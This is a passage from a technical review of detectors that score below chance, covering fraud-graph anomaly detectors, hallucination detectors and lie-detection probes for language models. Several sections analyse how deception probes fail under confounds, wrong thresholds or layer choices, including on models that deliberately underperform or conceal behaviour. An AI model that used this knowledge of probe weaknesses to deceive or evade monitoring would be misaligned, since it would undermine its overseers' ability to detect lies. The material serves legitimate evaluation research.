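EB-GAD avoided the wrong direction only partly by design. On Elliptic++, as on DGraph, its better score comes from its special rule for sparse networks, and halving either of two cutoffs in that rule would have lowered the Elliptic++ score to 0.303. Xu and colleagues set those cutoffs while working with these families of benchmarks, whereas the baselines had no comparable chance to be adapted to the Bitcoin data.

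### Reading an AUROC of 0.3

A reader who sees an AUROC of 0.3 in a table can check the possible causes from easiest to hardest.

1. Count the failures and non-failures and work out the standard error. If 0.3 is within about two standard errors of 0.5, treat the detector as being at chance. In a table with hundreds of results, ask for three or four.
2. Look at the same method's results on other datasets. If it is below chance nearly everywhere, suspect a sign mistake and compare the code with the original paper. If only this dataset is affected, see whether unrelated methods also fall below chance on it. If they do, the cause is more likely to be the dataset than the method.
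3. Shuffle the order of the test items and score them again. The AUROC should not change. If the detector was trained with cross-validation, shuffle the labels as well and repeat the training. The average should be 0.5.
4. Compare failures with non-failures that match them on length, time, task or whatever else might differ between the groups. If the score returns to about 0.5, a confound produced it. If it rises well above 0.5, as the rare-state detector's did, the native direction was right all along.
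5. If the score is still about 0.3, treat the reversal as real for this dataset. Choose the sign on labelled items outside the test set, and report the native score next to the new one.

Many papers give enough information only for the first two steps. The others require the individual scores, which researchers could publish with their code.

### Whether a reversed sign carries over

Reversing a score helps someone without labels only if the reversal also works on new data. Xu and colleagues' main table allows a rough test of this with Deep Isolation Forest, which scored below 0.5 on six of the 11 datasets and above 0.5 on five. Its average was 0.467, and reversing the score on every dataset would raise that to 0.533, so neither direction is much use as a general rule.

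The rule is unreliable even within financial fraud. Suppose an analyst reversed Deep Isolation Forest's scores on the two financial networks outside the Bitcoin data because of its result on Elliptic. On T-Finance, a network of transactions between accounts, the reversed method would score 0.645, higher than every baseline without reversal. On DGraph, the network of borrowers, reversal would lower its score from 0.642, the best baseline result there, to 0.358. Elliptic++ doesn't provide an independent test because it describes the same transactions as Elliptic.

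In Elliptic, an analyst who checked about 100 random transactions would find around ten illicit ones. That would be enough to tell, more than 99% of the time, whether high or low Deep Isolation Forest scores indicate illicit transactions. To use the information in the below-chance baselines, a bank therefore needs some labels, which it could get by investigating 100 transactions.

To settle the dispute over results like these, researchers would have to give every method the same small labelled sample. The baselines would use it to choose their signs, and EB-GAD would use it to choose between its scores. The researchers would then test the methods on the remaining transactions and on several fraud networks not used to develop any of them. For each new network, they would report results twice, once using a fresh labelled sample and once using the signs learned on Elliptic. If the baselines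 beat EB-GAD with fresh samples, their native scores would have understated their performance. If they also beat it with the signs from Elliptic, users without labels could benefit too, and the main argument for keeping the native direction would fail.

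## Scores below chance in hallucination and lie detection

Some detectors learn from labels which end of their scale indicates a failure. Others rely on an assumption, such as that a model's answers vary more when it is wrong. For a few, neither end indicates a failure until someone chooses one. All three kinds can score below chance on language models, and researchers have handled such scores inconsistently.

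### A footnote for one method but not another

*PARALLAX* reverses one of its own low scores but not a baseline's. Its activation-variance detector, which compares ten sampled answers, scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, and a note under the main table says that reversing it gives 0.73, level with the study's main detector, DRIFT. The baseline HalluShift scored 0.31 on HaluBench and would score 0.69 if reversed, but it has no such note. The text lists it among five baselines with "near-chance" scores of 0.49 to 0.62. In the table, only one of the five falls in that range, while three score 0.67 and HalluShift scores 0.31.

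The next table compares the study's lowest scores with sampling noise. It shows how many standard errors each score is below 0.5, first for a test on the held-out fifth of the data and then for a test on all the items.

| Detector | Dataset | AUROC | Distance, held-out fifth | Distance, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation variance | TruthfulQA | 0.27 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| HalluShift | HaluBench | 0.31 | 3.3 | 7.4 |
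| HalluShift | TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| PRISM | RAGTruth | 0.39 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

The last column is probably the right one for HaluBench, because DRIFT's confidence interval on that benchmark, 0.889 to 0.938, is about as wide as 500 items would give and less than half as wide as 100 would give. With either number of items, HalluShift's 0.31 is too low to be explained by chance.

HalluShift may fall below chance because its score is read in the wrong direction. *PARALLAX* computes it as a single cosine distance between activations at 60% and 85% of the model's depth, and there is no obvious reason why a hallucination should make that distance larger rather than smaller. HalluShift never scored above 0.52 on the six datasets, and reversing the direction on all six would raise its average from 0.45 to 0.55. On HaluBench, the reversed score would beat every label-free baseline and narrowly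 pass the study's own self-supervised method, which scored 0.68. It would still be far behind DRIFT and the older supervised probe SAPLMA, which both scored 0.91.

The reversal that the study does make is harder to justify. The study explains it by noting that TruthfulQA's false answers are popular myths, which models repeat confidently and so with little variation. But it describes the detector as a logistic probe, which should have learned from its training labels that low variation goes with false answers. A score of 0.27 on the dataset the probe was trained on suggests a fault in the procedure.

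That fault could lie in how the study split the data. Each of TruthfulQA's 817 questions appears twice, once with a true answer and once with a false one. The study balanced the labels across the split but mentions no step to keep pairs together. If the ten sampled answers depended only on the question, both items in a pair would have nearly the same features and opposite labels. A probe trained on one item would then tend to misclassify the other. It would score below chance even if it had learned nothing about truth, and the reversed score of 0.73 would be an artefact of the split.

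DRIFT itself reverses when it moves between datasets. Versions trained on RAGTruth, MedHallu and a legal dataset scored 0.31, 0.33 and 0.35 on HaluBench. These scores are about six or seven standard errors below chance if the test used all 500 items. Each version learned a direction from labels, and that direction was wrong on HaluBench. The study nevertheless treats these results as a collapse in performance, and elsewhere it describes DRIFT as immune to the inversion that affects other probes.

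### The same detector on five medical models

A reversal can also depend on which model produced the answers. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on five vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The test set had 4,392 questions, twelve for each of 366 endoscopy images. Another model, GREEN, scored each answer against an expert-verified reference, and any answer with less than a perfect score counted as a hallucination.

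Four of the detectors below sample ten further answers and check them for disagreement. RadFlag checks whether the samples support the original answer, and VASE is a version of semantic entropy that also alters the image slightly. MaxEnt uses only the model's greatest uncertainty about any one token. ReXTrust is a classifier that takes activations as input and is trained on up to 2,400 labelled answers per model.

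| Detector | MedGemma-4B | LLaVA-Med-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-7B | MedGemma-27B | Lingshu-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadFlag | 0.370 | 0.471 | 0.456 | 0.547 | 0.453 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI version) | 0.501 | 0.763 | 0.555 | 0.562 | 0.428 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.393 | 0.447 | 0.490 | 0.578 | 0.529 |
| VASE | 0.402 | 0.449 | 0.484 | 0.584 | 0.499 |
| MaxEnt | 0.595 | 0.616 | 0.553 | 0.809 | 0.747 |
| ReXTrust | 0.930 | 0.905 | 0.799 | 0.904 | 0.914 |

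RadFlag's score of 0.370 on MedGemma-4B is about 13 standard errors below chance if every answer is treated as independent. That overstates the certainty, because answers about the same image are related, but the score is still 3.6 standard errors below chance if each image counts as a single item. Counted that way, the 0.547 on MedGemma-27B is only 1.5 standard errors above chance, so RadFlag may be no better than guessing there. Reversing RadFlag's scores everywhere would give an average of 0.54.

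Lawal and colleagues reversed no scores. They attribute the below-chance scores to "confident confabulation", in which a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. Shown an image of the cecum, for example, Lingshu-32B answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples. This breaks the assumption that wrong answers vary more than correct ones, but it does not fully explain RadFlag's result. On MedGemma-4B, 15.3% of the hallucinations had at least 80% agreement among samples. If RadFlag had ranked all of these below every correct answer and performed at chance on the rest, its AUROC would have been 0.42. It scored 0.37, so many of the other hallucinations must also have looked more consistent than the correct answers.

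The mix of questions might explain the difference. If a model errs most often on questions with one-word answers, its samples will vary little on the questions it gets wrong. Scoring each kind of question separately would test this, as it did for RAGTruth.

The labels used to train ReXTrust could also have been used to choose the sign of each of the other detectors' scores. On MedGemma-4B, RadFlag would then have scored 0.63 and replaced MaxEnt as the best alternative to ReXTrust. Semantic entropy and VASE would also have passed MaxEnt. ReXTrust's lead would have shrunk only from 33.5 points to 30, but the ranking would have changed for readers choosing a detector that doesn't need activations.

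### A calibration bit for the new score

Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, explicitly allows the sign of a new hallucination score to differ between tasks. The score treats a model's attention (the weights that control how much each token draws on the others) as a network, and measures how far the network's eigenvalues depart from those of a random matrix. The departure is larger for hallucinations than for correct answers on four question-answering datasets, but smaller on two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH-500. Khazem therefore uses labelled examples to set the sign for each task, and calls this "a single calibration bit per task".

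The paper presents this score as fully unsupervised and reports an average AUROC of 0.71 over six models and six datasets. It does not specify whether the average includes the reversals. If it does, they could account for the score's lead over perplexity, which averaged 0.64. For example, if the reversed score reaches 0.60 on the two mathematics datasets, using the same sign on all six datasets would lower the overall average to 0.64. If the reversed score reaches 0.71 there, the average would fall to 0.57.

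The paper mentions no calibration bit for perplexity or maximum softmax probability. Maximum softmax probability averaged 0.53 over the same 36 combinations, so some of its results could easily be below 0.5, and reversing those would raise the average. The other six baselines raise different problems, because two are probes that learn their direction from labels, and Khazem took the scores of the other four from earlier papers that used different test conditions.

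Khazem also proves a lower bound on the score's AUROC when its sign is set correctly. With the separations measured in the experiments, this bound is at most 0.31, so the proof does not guarantee that the score beats chance, which is 0.5.

A score that needs a calibration bit is not label-free, and its baselines should be given the same bit. It is reasonable to ask users for the bit, and the paper warns them not to deploy the score without it.

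### Methods that find an axis but not a direction

Some methods cannot have a native direction, because nothing in them distinguishes one end of the scale from the other. The best-known example is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced it as a way to find what a model knows without labels or the model's own answers.

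CCS starts from yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals. It feeds the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the activations. It subtracts the average activation of each group so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves matter less. It then trains a probe that turns the two activations into probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that each version is true. The probe minimises

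[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

averaged over the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" has exactly the same loss as one that gives 0.1 and 0.9. The training therefore cannot determine which end means "true".

Burns and colleagues scored both readings on each test set and kept the more accurate one, which is an oracle flip. With 400 test questions, this adds about two percentage points to the accuracy of a useless probe and almost nothing to that of a good one. CCS averaged 71.2%, against 67.2% for asking the model directly and balancing its answers, so noise from the flip does not explain the whole lead. But the flip also moves any probe with a real signal in the wrong direction from below chance to above it, and the average accuracy does not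 show how often that happened.

They also suggest using conjunctions to set the direction without labels. This can work because a conjunction is true only if both of its parts are, so most conjunctions of randomly paired statements will be false. The end of the scale where most of them fall should therefore be the false end.

Principal component analysis has the same ambiguity. It finds the line along which the data vary most, but not which direction along that line should count as positive. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, call the choice of direction "truth-disambiguation". They applied it in the same way to CCS, a principal-component method and k-means, which sorts activations into two clusters.

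Their main objection is that the axis itself may have nothing to do with truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, a probe can give *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when the property holds and the reverse when it does not. Both terms of the CCS loss are then zero, so the loss does not favor truth over that property. This proves only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training finds them.

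"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested three methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), k-means and a principal-component method, on activations from the large language model Chinchilla-70B. The prompts were about film reviews, and each had the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random. All three methods fell to 50% accuracy on whether the review was positive. The principal-component method and k-means learned which word was in the prompt instead, as did CCS in many of its 50 runs. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, and the methods learned her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review.

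Choosing whichever direction of a probe scores better can hide this kind of failure. In the experiment, Alice's opinions were random, so neither direction beat chance. If she had been wrong about 80% of the reviews, a probe that tracked her opinions would have been 20% accurate. Reversing it would have raised its accuracy to 80%, and it would have looked like a good detector of truth for as long as Alice stayed mostly wrong.

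Later methods still need labels at this step. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, looks for the answer that a model recognises as correct among several options. A "label-free" version uses a principal component, but Dingeto still uses labels to choose the component. This version was almost as accurate as the supervised one on a standard set of exam questions, at 0.812 against 0.825. A few labels may be enough, since the supervised version reached 0.82 on one model instructed to deceive, using only ten questions that the model was known to answer correctly.

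### Lie detectors tested on role-play

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence on reversed lie detectors. It tests whether a probe can recognise a falsehood when the model is playing someone who believes it. The 15 personas include a flat-earther, a citizen of the Star Trek universe and a medieval physician. Three models answered 1,486 questions both as an ordinary assistant and in character, giving 8,916 responses. A language model filtered the answers, and the first author checked the answers that passed by hand.

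Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently claims as an ordinary assistant. This differs from the usual definition, under which a flat-earther who calls the Earth flat is not lying. They justify their choice on safety grounds, since the user reads the same false statement whether or not it is a lie in the usual sense.

In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. A probe can do well just by recognising the persona prompt, because every false answer follows it and no true answer does. The second test removes this clue by placing true and false answers alike after the persona prompt.

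Three further tests set truth against a possible confound:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points, until the wrong answer to the next question is the more likely one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands, for example, an integer in square brackets. The correct answer breaks the rule, as in "(13)", and the wrong one follows it, as in "[11]". Other items demand parentheses, so neither kind of bracket goes with truth overall.

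The paper counts eight earlier probes, but its tables list nine because one appears in two versions. All are linear and differ mainly in their training data. These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B. A score above 0.5 means the probe usually ranks correct answers as more truthful than false ones.

| Probe | Training contrast | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
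|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | The same, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | Characters who are honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
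| Zou RepE | Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Cooney "Did you lie?" | Replies to that follow-up question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy DolusChat | Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| MacDiarmid contrast pair | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
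| Goldowsky-Dill self-description | "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' probe | Facts, including answers that disobey instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Sampling noise is a minor issue here. The compliance test has 200 answers of each kind, so even the score of 0.393 is 3.7 standard errors below chance.

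The self-description probe shows why a sign chosen from results may not hold elsewhere. Its developers chose its direction from their own experiments, and it is the opposite of what the question's wording suggests. Von Klinski and colleagues call the probe "continuously inverted", but it falls below chance in only two of the five columns. Reversing it would raise those two to 0.804 and 1.000 but lower the others to 0.345, 0.357 and 0.044. The pattern also changes between models, so neither sign makes the probe a usable lie detector. On compliance, it scores 0.956 on Llama but 0.082 on Gemma 3 27B.

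### What the compliance scores measure

The other eight probes score between 0.032 and 0.393 on compliance. Reversing the lowest-scoring probe would raise its score to 0.968, but it would then be detecting disobedience rather than lies.

The probes may still contain information about truth despite these scores. If a probe also responds to whether an answer follows instructions, its AUROC depends on how often the true answers in the dataset follow instructions and how often the false ones do. Suppose a probe's score rises by 1 when an answer is true and by 2 when it follows instructions, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If only the false answers follow instructions, as in this test, the AUROC is 0.24. If following instructions is unrelated to truth, it is 0.69, and if only the true answers follow instructions, it is 0.98.

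A control in the paper shows the same thing with real data. When the same true and false answers follow the ordinary assistant prompt instead of the persona prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe scores 0.991 rather than 0.328. Seven of the nine earlier probes also improve with this change. The low scores therefore do not come merely from giving the model text it would not have written in that context.

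The "Did you lie?" probe may classify disobedience as lying, since a true answer disobeys the instruction to be a flat-earther. Its score of 0.141 on compliance suggests this explanation. A score of 0.328 would count as a success if a probe were supposed to track the persona's beliefs. However, this probe scored 0.993 on the persona-belief test because its output matched the facts, which is evidence that it does not track those beliefs.

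Compliance doesn't fully explain the scores below chance either. On Gemma 4 31B, the same probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confound tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain to be found.

A more informative test would add answers such as "[13]" and "(11)" to the two existing ones, to cover all four combinations of true or false and obedient or disobedient. Researchers could then measure how strongly each probe responds to truth when obedience is held constant.

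### A probe built for the test

The winning probe had an advantage on two of the three confound tests because its training data include questions where the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, but the correct answer is still labelled as honest. In those examples, the false answer complies with the prompt and has more than 99% of the probability. The probe therefore learned to ignore both compliance and likelihood before the researchers tested it on them. They acknowledge that its perfect scores on those two tests are not very surprising.

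The persona tests are better evidence, though not fully independent. When both answers share the persona prompt, truth again conflicts with obedience and likelihood, so the training helps there as well. The private-belief test is further from the training data. The chat version of the Marks/Bürger probe scored 0.791 on it, and adding the disobedient answers to the same two topics raised its score to 1.000. The same change raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the score with a shared persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.975.

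The two versions differ only in their training data, so this comparison is strong evidence that the new data helps. It also suggests that the other probes could improve with similar examples. Because the study retrained only this one, the result is weak evidence that the other methods are inferior.

The lead is also smaller on other models. On Gemma 3 27B, three earlier probes beat the new one with the original prompts, and DolusChat beat it by 0.934 to 0.900 with a shared persona prompt. The new probe was the only one, though, to score at least 0.900 on both persona tests on all three models.

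### When a low score counts against the baseline

The table compares how five papers from 2026 handled low scores. It includes Xu and colleagues' work on fraud because they published both signs for some baselines. Each paper is included because it contains reversed scores, so the table cannot show how common such scores are.

| Paper | Results below 0.5 | Treatment of existing methods | Treatment of its own method |
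|---|---|---|---|
| *PARALLAX* | 20 of 84 baseline results | Sign kept; HalluShift's 0.31 described as near chance | One score reversed in a note |
| Lawal and colleagues | 14 of 45 | Sign kept; warning against using RadFlag without validation | No new method |
| Khazem | No baseline average | No reversal mentioned | Sign set for each task |
| Von Klinski and colleagues | 44 of 135 for earlier probes, on three models | Sign kept; low scores used to diagnose confounds | Never below 0.5 |
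| Xu and colleagues | Several baselines, on some datasets | Sign kept; both signs reported for two baselines | Chooses between scores without labels, by rules developed on similar benchmarks |

A score below chance counts most heavily against a baseline when the baseline scores above chance in other settings and a user could not tell the settings apart in advance. RadFlag and the self-description probe both have this problem. Tuning the sign on one model would not make either reliable on the next, so their low scores cannot be excused as a failure to reverse the sign.

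When an irrelevant change to the test moves the score from one side of 0.5 to the other, the score depends on the test as much as on the detector. The "Did you lie?" probe has a serious weakness, but neither 0.328 nor 0.991 is an estimate of how well it would work in practice. Estimating that would require data in which obedience and truth go together about as often as they do in real use.

A comparison is unfair when labels set the sign of one method's score but not those of its competitors. This matters most when the new method is presented as needing no labels. If every baseline that scores below chance were reversed, ReXTrust, which learns from labels, would still lead by at least nine points on all five medical models. But older methods would beat Xu and colleagues' detector on the Bitcoin data, and could also beat Khazem's unsupervised score.

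## How much results change when baselines are tuned or reproduced correctly

A baseline can look worse than it is because of its score's sign or other settings. Audits in other fields showed that tuning a baseline can erase a new method's lead. For failure detectors, the evidence comes from scattered studies, and the size of the effect varies widely. Better settings raised a baseline's AUROC by about 0.01 in one study and by 0.83 on a single dataset in another.

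### Settings that can weaken a baseline

Most probes read activations from one layer of the model. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier on each layer of several models. The best layer was always in the middle, but its position varied a lot between models and datasets. A probe may therefore score lower than it could if researchers copy the layer number from a paper about another model.

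Results also depend on which token's activations a probe reads. Many probes use the last token of the answer, when the model may be repeating itself or drifting off the subject. Wang, Cao and colleagues got better results by reading activations at the end of the first sentence, and this change improved every baseline they tried.

Other probes average over many tokens, a method called pooling. The forum post *A deception probe result changed when I averaged different* describes tests on 912 responses, some from a model that was deliberately underperforming. A probe that averaged over the whole response had an AUROC of 0.221, and one that averaged over the last four tokens had 0.577. The author trained the two probes separately, so the gap reflects training as well as scoring. Parrack's *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black to White Performance Boost* found instead that averaging over all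 tokens worked best and that single tokens did worse. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared three kinds of pooling on one model and concluded that the best choice depends on the behaviour and the data.

Detectors that compare newly sampled answers depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperatures near zero, all the answers are identical, so every question gets the same score and the AUROC is 0.5. If the temperature is too high, correct answers vary as much as false ones.

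The number of fresh answers can matter just as much. Suppose each fresh answer disagrees with the original 40% of the time when the original is wrong and 10% of the time when it is correct. A detector that counts disagreements would have an AUROC of 0.65 with one fresh answer, 0.86 with five and 0.95 with ten. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the gains would usually be smaller, but a baseline limited to one or two fresh answers could still score much lower than it would with more.

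Judges and self-evaluation depend on the wording of the prompt, and any detector that makes decisions depends on its threshold. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compares two prompts for a judge that checks clinical notes written by AI. The better prompt came with a rule to flag any note that scored below 10, because nearly all the clean notes in the original tests scored exactly 10. This rule flagged 44.2% of real notes with no known error. Flagging only notes below 8 cut false alarms to 5.2% and caught 32.2% of the notes with errors. The other prompt caught a smaller share at every threshold with a similar rate of false alarms, so the ranking of the two prompts held on real notes even though the original threshold did not work well there.

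### Moving a lie probe to the middle layer

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of how a baseline's settings affect a new detector's lead. It uses Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. The benchmark's standard probe reads Llama-3.3-70B at layer 20 of 80, and the paper compares it with a probe trained by the same recipe at layer 40. On a dataset in which the model falsely denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40.

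Their own label-free detector compares a model's activations when the model plays dishonest and honest characters. The table shows the detector's average AUROC on each model's datasets and its lead over the two versions of the probe.

| Model | New detector | Lead over the benchmark's probe | Lead over the same kind of probe at the middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.899 | 0.217 | 0.121 |
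| Gemma-3-27B | 0.900 | 0.373 | 0.117 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.762 | 0.192 | No clear difference |

Moving the baseline to the middle layer removed 44% of the new detector's lead on Llama, 69% on Gemma and almost all of it on Mistral. On a fourth model, Qwen2.5-72B, the new detector scored 0.441 and had no lead to begin with. Al Zami and colleagues had chosen the middle layer in advance, so the choice was not based on its test results.

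On Llama, better training data removed most of the new detector's remaining lead. When Al Zami and colleagues trained the middle-layer probe on labelled examples of Llama's own lies and honest answers, the probe's average rose by another 0.100 and the lead shrank to 0.021. This last comparison is less even, because the probe had 1,634 labelled lies and the new detector had none.

New methods are also sensitive to such choices. Al Zami and colleagues compared their detector with 30 published entries to a lie-detection competition. When they discarded the tokens in which the models reasoned before answering, the detector averaged 0.705 and would have placed 11th. With those tokens included, it averaged 0.799 and would have placed third.

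### The Apollo probe's 96%

Correct reproduction can also make a baseline weaker. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their deception probe, which is widely used, caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues used this probe as a baseline and could reproduce the figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code.

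The probe gives every token a score and averages the scores over the response. According to the paper, the threshold should be the value that 1% of ordinary, harmless responses exceed. The code instead pools the tokens from all those responses and takes the 99th percentile of their scores. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold as described, the detection rate fell from 96% to 73.2% on a dataset of characters who have a reason to lie.

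The probe's scores are the same either way, so its AUROC does not change. But a lower detection rate means the corrected threshold is higher, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of the ordinary responses.

Differences in length could explain this. Suppose that, of 100 ordinary responses, 95 have 200 tokens each and five have two. The five short ones make up 5% of the responses but about 0.05% of the tokens, so they hardly affect the pooled percentile. If all five have high averages, the pooled threshold will flag all of them, which is five times the intended rate.

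The error would have made later detectors look worse in any comparison with the published figure. A new method that caught 80% of the deceptive responses at a true 1% false positive rate would have seemed much worse than the Apollo probe, although it was better. Parrack's poster, which appeared before the correction, reports that the probe caught 97% at the same nominal rate across five datasets. Anyone relying on that number should check how Parrack set the threshold.

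Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the detection rate. They do not seem to have replied publicly to the correction, though Cooney and colleagues thank one of them, Bilal Chughtai, for discussion and feedback.

### An AUROC of 0.75 with a balanced accuracy of 0.52

On models trained to conceal a behaviour, the Apollo probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of 0.52, which Cooney and colleagues call "near chance". The choice of threshold can explain the gap.

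Suppose the scores for lies and honest answers follow normal distributions with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.75 then means that the two averages are 0.95 standard deviations apart, and the threshold determines what share of lies is caught and what share of honest answers is wrongly flagged.

| Honest answers flagged | Lies caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.54 |
| 10% | 37% | 0.64 |
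| 32% | 68% | 0.68 |

The last row shows the highest balanced accuracy that any threshold can reach. A threshold that flags about 0.4% of the honest answers would give a balanced accuracy of 0.52, as would one so low that it flags nearly everything. So the probe's decisions are near chance at the chosen threshold, even though its ranking of the answers is moderately informative. The other probe had the same AUROC but reached 0.65, close to the maximum in this example, so its threshold probably suited these models better. A third detector, based on answers to unrelated questions, had an AUROC of only 0.62. Even the best threshold would give it a balanced accuracy of about 0.59, so the threshold explains less of its low result. All of these figures are medians over several models, so the calculation is only a guide.

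Setting the threshold on more suitable data may not help much. When Al Zami and colleagues set it on each dataset's own honest answers instead of on ordinary instructions, balanced accuracy changed by a few hundredths at most. The 1% limit on false alarms is strict enough to hold down the balanced accuracy of any detector with a moderate AUROC. Loosening it would catch more lies but raise more false alarms. An auditor studying one model might accept that, but a company monitoring millions of conversations would not.

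Poor tuning probably doesn't fully explain the Apollo probe's result. Cooney and colleagues searched over layers, types of classifier and other settings, using separate examples of models prompted to lie. The probe also did badly when they merely prompted a model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, with an AUROC of 0.68 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

### ReDeEP's settings on another dataset

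ReDeEP, the hallucination detector that barely beat a rule based on task type, does not train on labels, but it needs different settings for different datasets. These are the AUROCs Dubanowska and colleagues got when they ran it on Llama-3-8B answers in two datasets, RAGTruth and Dolly, with settings tuned on each.

| Tested on | Settings from RAGTruth | Settings from Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.754 | 0.723 |
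| Dolly | 0.501 | 0.622 |

With the wrong settings, ReDeEP's score fell by 0.03 on RAGTruth and to chance on Dolly. Researchers who used it as a baseline on a new dataset and copied the RAGTruth settings could therefore report a chance result that is weak evidence about the method. The size of the drop on Dolly is uncertain. The reported recall of 0.8684 equals 33 out of 38, which suggests that the test had only 38 hallucinations. The standard error would then be at least 0.047. The Dolly score of 0.622 may also be too high, because ReDeEP's developers used all of Dolly as their test set, which would have left no separate items for tuning.

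Dubanowska and colleagues also compared ReDeEP with plain logistic regression on the model's activations, trained on labels.

| Test | Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP | Llama-2-7B, logistic regression | Llama-3-8B, ReDeEP | Llama-3-8B, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, all tasks | 0.732 | 0.795 | 0.753 | 0.700 |
| RAGTruth, questions | 0.636 | 0.690 | 0.597 | 0.875 |
| RAGTruth, data-to-text | 0.395 | 0.656 | 0.508 | 0.500 |
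| RAGTruth, summaries | 0.577 | 0.638 | 0.559 | 0.517 |
| SQuAD | 0.516 | 0.686 | 0.585 | 0.700 |
| Dolly | 0.574 | 0.806 | 0.685 | 0.690 |

Logistic regression won every comparison on Llama-2-7B but only three of six on Llama-3-8B, one of them by 0.005. Its RAGTruth scores may be inflated, because Dubanowska and colleagues report the "best result" over layers and mention no validation set for choosing the layer. With two reading points in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, they had 64 probes to choose from. If the probes' errors have a correlation of 0.75, picking the best of 64 on a test of this size would add about 0.03 to the score, less than half of the 0.063 lead on the combined RAGTruth tasks.

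The table may, however, understate how well logistic regression performs. In nine of the twelve comparisons, its reported AUROC is within 0.001 of its reported recall. This would happen if the researchers averaged recall over the two classes and computed AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of the underlying scores. Reducing scores to verdicts discards most of the ranking and usually lowers AUROC.

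### Default and tuned anomaly detectors

In anomaly detection, researchers have studied tuning for longer, and much of the argument concerns which data to tune on. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) objected to tuning a detector on the same kind of unusual images that appear in the test. They proposed three datasets: one of normal images, one of unusual images for tuning, and one of a different kind of unusual images for testing. Under this scheme, existing methods had low accuracy on realistic images, contrary to earlier results. Tuning on the kind of unusual images used in the test would inflate a baseline's score as well as a new method's, so the way to strengthen a baseline is to tune it on other kinds.

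*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids unequal tuning by running 30 methods on 57 datasets with default settings. No label-free method was significantly better than the others, but the benchmark cannot show which would be best after tuning. If a paper tunes a new detector and copies the other scores from ADBench, the comparison is no longer equal.

It is less clear whether users could tune without labels. Zhao and Akoglu's large gains over default settings depended on labelled results from older datasets. *The Need for Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested strategies for choosing among 297 combinations of detector and settings without labels, on 39 datasets. Some were no better than picking at random, and none beat Isolation Forest with its default settings. Default settings may therefore be close to the best choice for users with no labelled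 data of any kind. Tuning with labelled data from similar problems can probably improve on the defaults, both for users and for baselines in papers.

### When tuning changes little

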